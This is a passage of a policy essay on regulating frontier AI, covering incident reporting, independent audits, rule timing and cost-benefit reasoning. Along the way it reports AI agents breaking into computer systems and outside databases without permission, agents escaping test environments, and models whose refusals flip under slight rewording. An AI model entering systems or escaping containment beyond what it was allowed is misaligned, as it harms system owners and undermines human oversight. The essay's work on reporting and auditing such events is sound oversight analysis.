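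Levy and Perl propose that a regulator choose an acceptable failure rate and that AI systems be statistically tested against it. Their method covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, and it requires sampling the situations the system will face. Such sampling is feasible for a car's automatic brakes but much harder for a general-purpose agent that can try almost anything.

### Reports of near misses

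A reporting law has to specify which events count, who must report them, what the reports must include and who may read them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They warn that compliance can be low even when reports are compulsory, as it is with reports of reactions to vaccines. Reading the reports is also expensive. The US cybersecurity agency's system for compulsory reports may cost billions of dollars over ten years.

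Two of the working group's suggestions look worse after the incidents of 2026. It recommended starting with a narrow set of harms so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones. California's definitions were narrow, and OpenAI's break-in fell outside them. The group also suggested that a developer might not have to report incidents if it had tested its model enough before release and published a summary, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. However, the group also wanted agencies to review the definitions often and have the power to widen them.

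A law can define reportable incidents narrowly and still cover near misses. For example, it could require a report whenever an AI agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission or gets out of a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt. An engineer can usually tell from the records whether either event happened, without judging whether a catastrophe was likely.

If a reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, a developer that never searches its records never has to report, however short the deadline is. The law should therefore require developers to monitor their agents and search old test runs, as Anthropic did voluntarily after OpenAI's admission.

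Companies that report their own breaches need some protection, as pilots have under NASA's scheme. A regulator could waive or reduce the fine for an unintentional breach that a company reports promptly, and impose a much larger fine if the company hides it. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or stop victims from suing. Otherwise, a reckless company could escape the consequences by reporting itself.

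A pilot reports a mistake personally, but an AI engineer may have to report one that their employer would rather keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. Releasing a model in breach of the company's safety policy may not be illegal, so an engineer who reported it could have no protection.

### Audits and inspections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check whether developers' safety and security claims are true. The auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such a requirement, though this does not affect the merits of the case for outside checks.

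The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and internal use of models. This matters because, in the Abbott case, FDA's inspectors found the problems only when they looked beyond the sterility tests and control records.

Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. A law that requires only "an audit" may therefore result in the weakest kind, so the law should state what auditors are entitled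 to see.

Audits can also be too infrequent. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft in Congress would have required audits twice a year, while the Illinois law requires them yearly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and that a major release or serious incident should trigger a new review. For example, if a developer passes an audit in January and releases a new model in March, the audit provides little evidence about the new model.

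Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop developers from looking for lenient auditors. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation, like the board that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for accounting firms.

Government inspectors could check the auditors' work. *Boiler Wrecks* suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a model. They have offices at nuclear plants but report to administrators elsewhere, which is meant to keep them independent of the plants' managers. Inspection can still fail if local officials don't enforce the rules. In 1865, 13 years after detailed boiler rules took effect, the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, killing an estimated 1,700 people. It had been running with a badly repaired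 boiler and far too many passengers.

A cheaper addition would be a law protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers' terms of service often forbid independent safety testing.

### Rules drafted before the next incident

A regulator can draft a rule before there is enough support to adopt it. The regulator would publish the draft for comment, estimate the costs and revise the text regularly. If an incident then creates support for action, the remaining work may take weeks instead of years. Work on the manufacturing clause in the 1962 drug law similarly began before there was enough support to pass it.

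The early internet shows how warnings can fail to bring reform. Researchers had been writing about weak computer security since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but Bommasani and colleagues write that policymakers responded to individual incidents rather than making structural reforms. Once the internet became a commercial network, its security flaws were much harder to remove.

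A prepared draft can also be out of date, or fit the last incident better than the next. A regulator could test it against hypothetical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent that disables a hospital's computers, by checking whether the draft would have covered the developer and what it would have required before the incident. If the evidence already justifies a rule, the regulator should adopt it now rather than hold the draft until an incident occurs.

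### What an 18-month delay could mean

A law's duties may not start until some time after it passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect after 18 months. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single index, and in September 2026 it estimated that the best model's score was rising by about 14 points a year. If that continues, the best score will rise by about 21 points before most of the provisions take effect.

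The illustrative figures below show how many points the best models would gain during different delays if progress continued at that rate or twice that rate.

| Delay | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 18 months | 21 | 42 |
| 26 months | 30 | 61 |

The last row adds the eight months that Congress took to pass a drug law after the elixir deaths.

These points measure capability, not danger, so 21 points does not correspond to any particular increase in risk. The two Californian policy reports better show how much can change in that time. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that most experts thought AI models could not independently carry out programming projects lasting several days, and that the worrying behaviour seen in tests was still harmless. Seventeen months later Singer and colleagues described models that had found unknown software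 flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

Delay does less harm when the product changes slowly. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. People died in the meantime, but the belt still suited the cars of 1968. An AI rule written for today's models may not suit the models in use when it takes effect.

Companies need time for some duties, such as hiring auditors. They need much less time to start reporting break-ins, keeping test records or protecting whistleblowers. A law could start those duties within weeks and give companies longer for the rest. FDA gave drug makers about six months to comply with its 1978 rules.

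### The case against early rules

The most serious objection to early AI rules is that legislators would probably base them on what the largest developers already do, because there are few other practices to copy. If those practices are wrong, the law would preserve them, other companies would spend their effort documenting them, and the largest developers would have a reason to defend them.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard example of the wrong practice becoming law. It required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had caused fatal accidents, but by the 1890s the same rule covered much lighter motor cars. Parliament did not abolish the flag and raise the speed limit until 1896.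 Critics have long blamed the Act for Britain's slow start in car manufacturing, although *Boiler Wrecks* does not try to prove that link.

AI rules could go out of date in much less than 31 years. They could also lead the few people who can judge whether an advanced model is dangerous to spend their time documenting poor tests instead of developing better ones. The completed paperwork may then wrongly reassure officials. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording or format of a request caused leading models to switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time. A model could therefore refuse a harmful request in a compulsory test but comply when a user words it slightly differently.

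Large companies can turn such rules to their advantage. The biggest American meatpackers at first opposed federal inspection in 1906, but came to support it once they saw that it could restore public confidence and that taxpayers would pay for the inspectors. Smaller competitors still had to pay to meet the new requirements. An AI law that cost every developer $5 million a year would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.025 percent of that revenue, but a company with $500 million would lose 1 percent. Exempting small companies would remove this burden, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

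This argument is convincing against a law that names particular tests or safeguards, but less so against duties to report break-ins, keep records and admit auditors, because these duties remain useful when the technology changes. People who make it also tend to compare an imperfect law with no law, when the likely alternative is lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues point out that courts usually end up dealing with the harms of a new technology if legislators have not. Courts handle these harms case by case, mostly after the damage is done.

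### When an uncertain rule is worth its cost

The value of a safety rule depends on how much risk it prevents. The figures here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cause 100 units of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units a year. A rule that prevents 30 percent of this risk is worth 0.6 units a year, while one that prevents 5 percent is worth 0.1.

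If the rule costs 0.3 units a year, it must prevent at least 15 percent of the risk to be worth having, and only the better version does. The result also depends on how likely the disaster is and how large the loss would be. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.2 percent, even the better version is worth only 0.06 units a year. If instead the loss is 1,000 units, even the worse version is worth 1.0. Any finite figure may understate the loss from a disaster from which society could not recover.

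Before a major harm, the government does not know whether a rule is good or bad. If the two are equally likely, the rule is worth 0.35 a year on average, or 0.05 after costs. If one year of evidence will reveal which kind it is, the government can then keep a good rule, which gains 0.3 a year after costs, or avoid a bad one. This is worth 0.15 a year on average.

| Policy | Average net gain over five years |
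|---|---:|
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if it does not work | 0.65 |
| Wait a year for evidence, then adopt the rule only if it works | 0.60 |
| Adopt the rule now with no way to repeal it | 0.25 |

With these figures, being able to repeal the rule matters far more than whether the government acts now or waits a year. Opponents of early rules are right that waiting is better than adopting a permanent rule of unknown quality. But the table's figures hold only if the evidence arrives even when the government does nothing. If developers will disclose it only when the law requires them to, a government that waits a year will know no more than it does today.

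### Review and expiry dates

A review clause makes a regulator reconsider a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. An expiry clause ends the rule unless someone renews it, so if legislators do nothing about an expiring safety duty, the companies that dislike it usually benefit. John Coffee made this argument about financial laws.

Legislators can also put an expiry date on a provision that weakens protection. For example, the June draft that Roll Call described would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The states would then have regained their power unless Congress acted again, so developers that wanted to avoid state laws would have had to persuade Congress to do so.

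For AI, the basic duties to manage risks and report incidents should be permanent, but the list of compulsory tests should expire about every two years. The regulator could renew a test only by publishing evidence that the test still finds real problems. To avoid a delay like the one with the NIH Guidelines, the law should also specify who may replace a test between reviews, and how.

Reviews can become a formality too, especially if a small agency has dozens of tests to consider. A test that has found nothing may be useless, or the models may have had no faults for it to find. Drug makers can tell the difference when they check a decontamination cycle, because they plant the bacterial spores themselves. A regulator could have a developer build a known fault into a copy of a model, without telling the testers, and see whether the compulsory test finds it.
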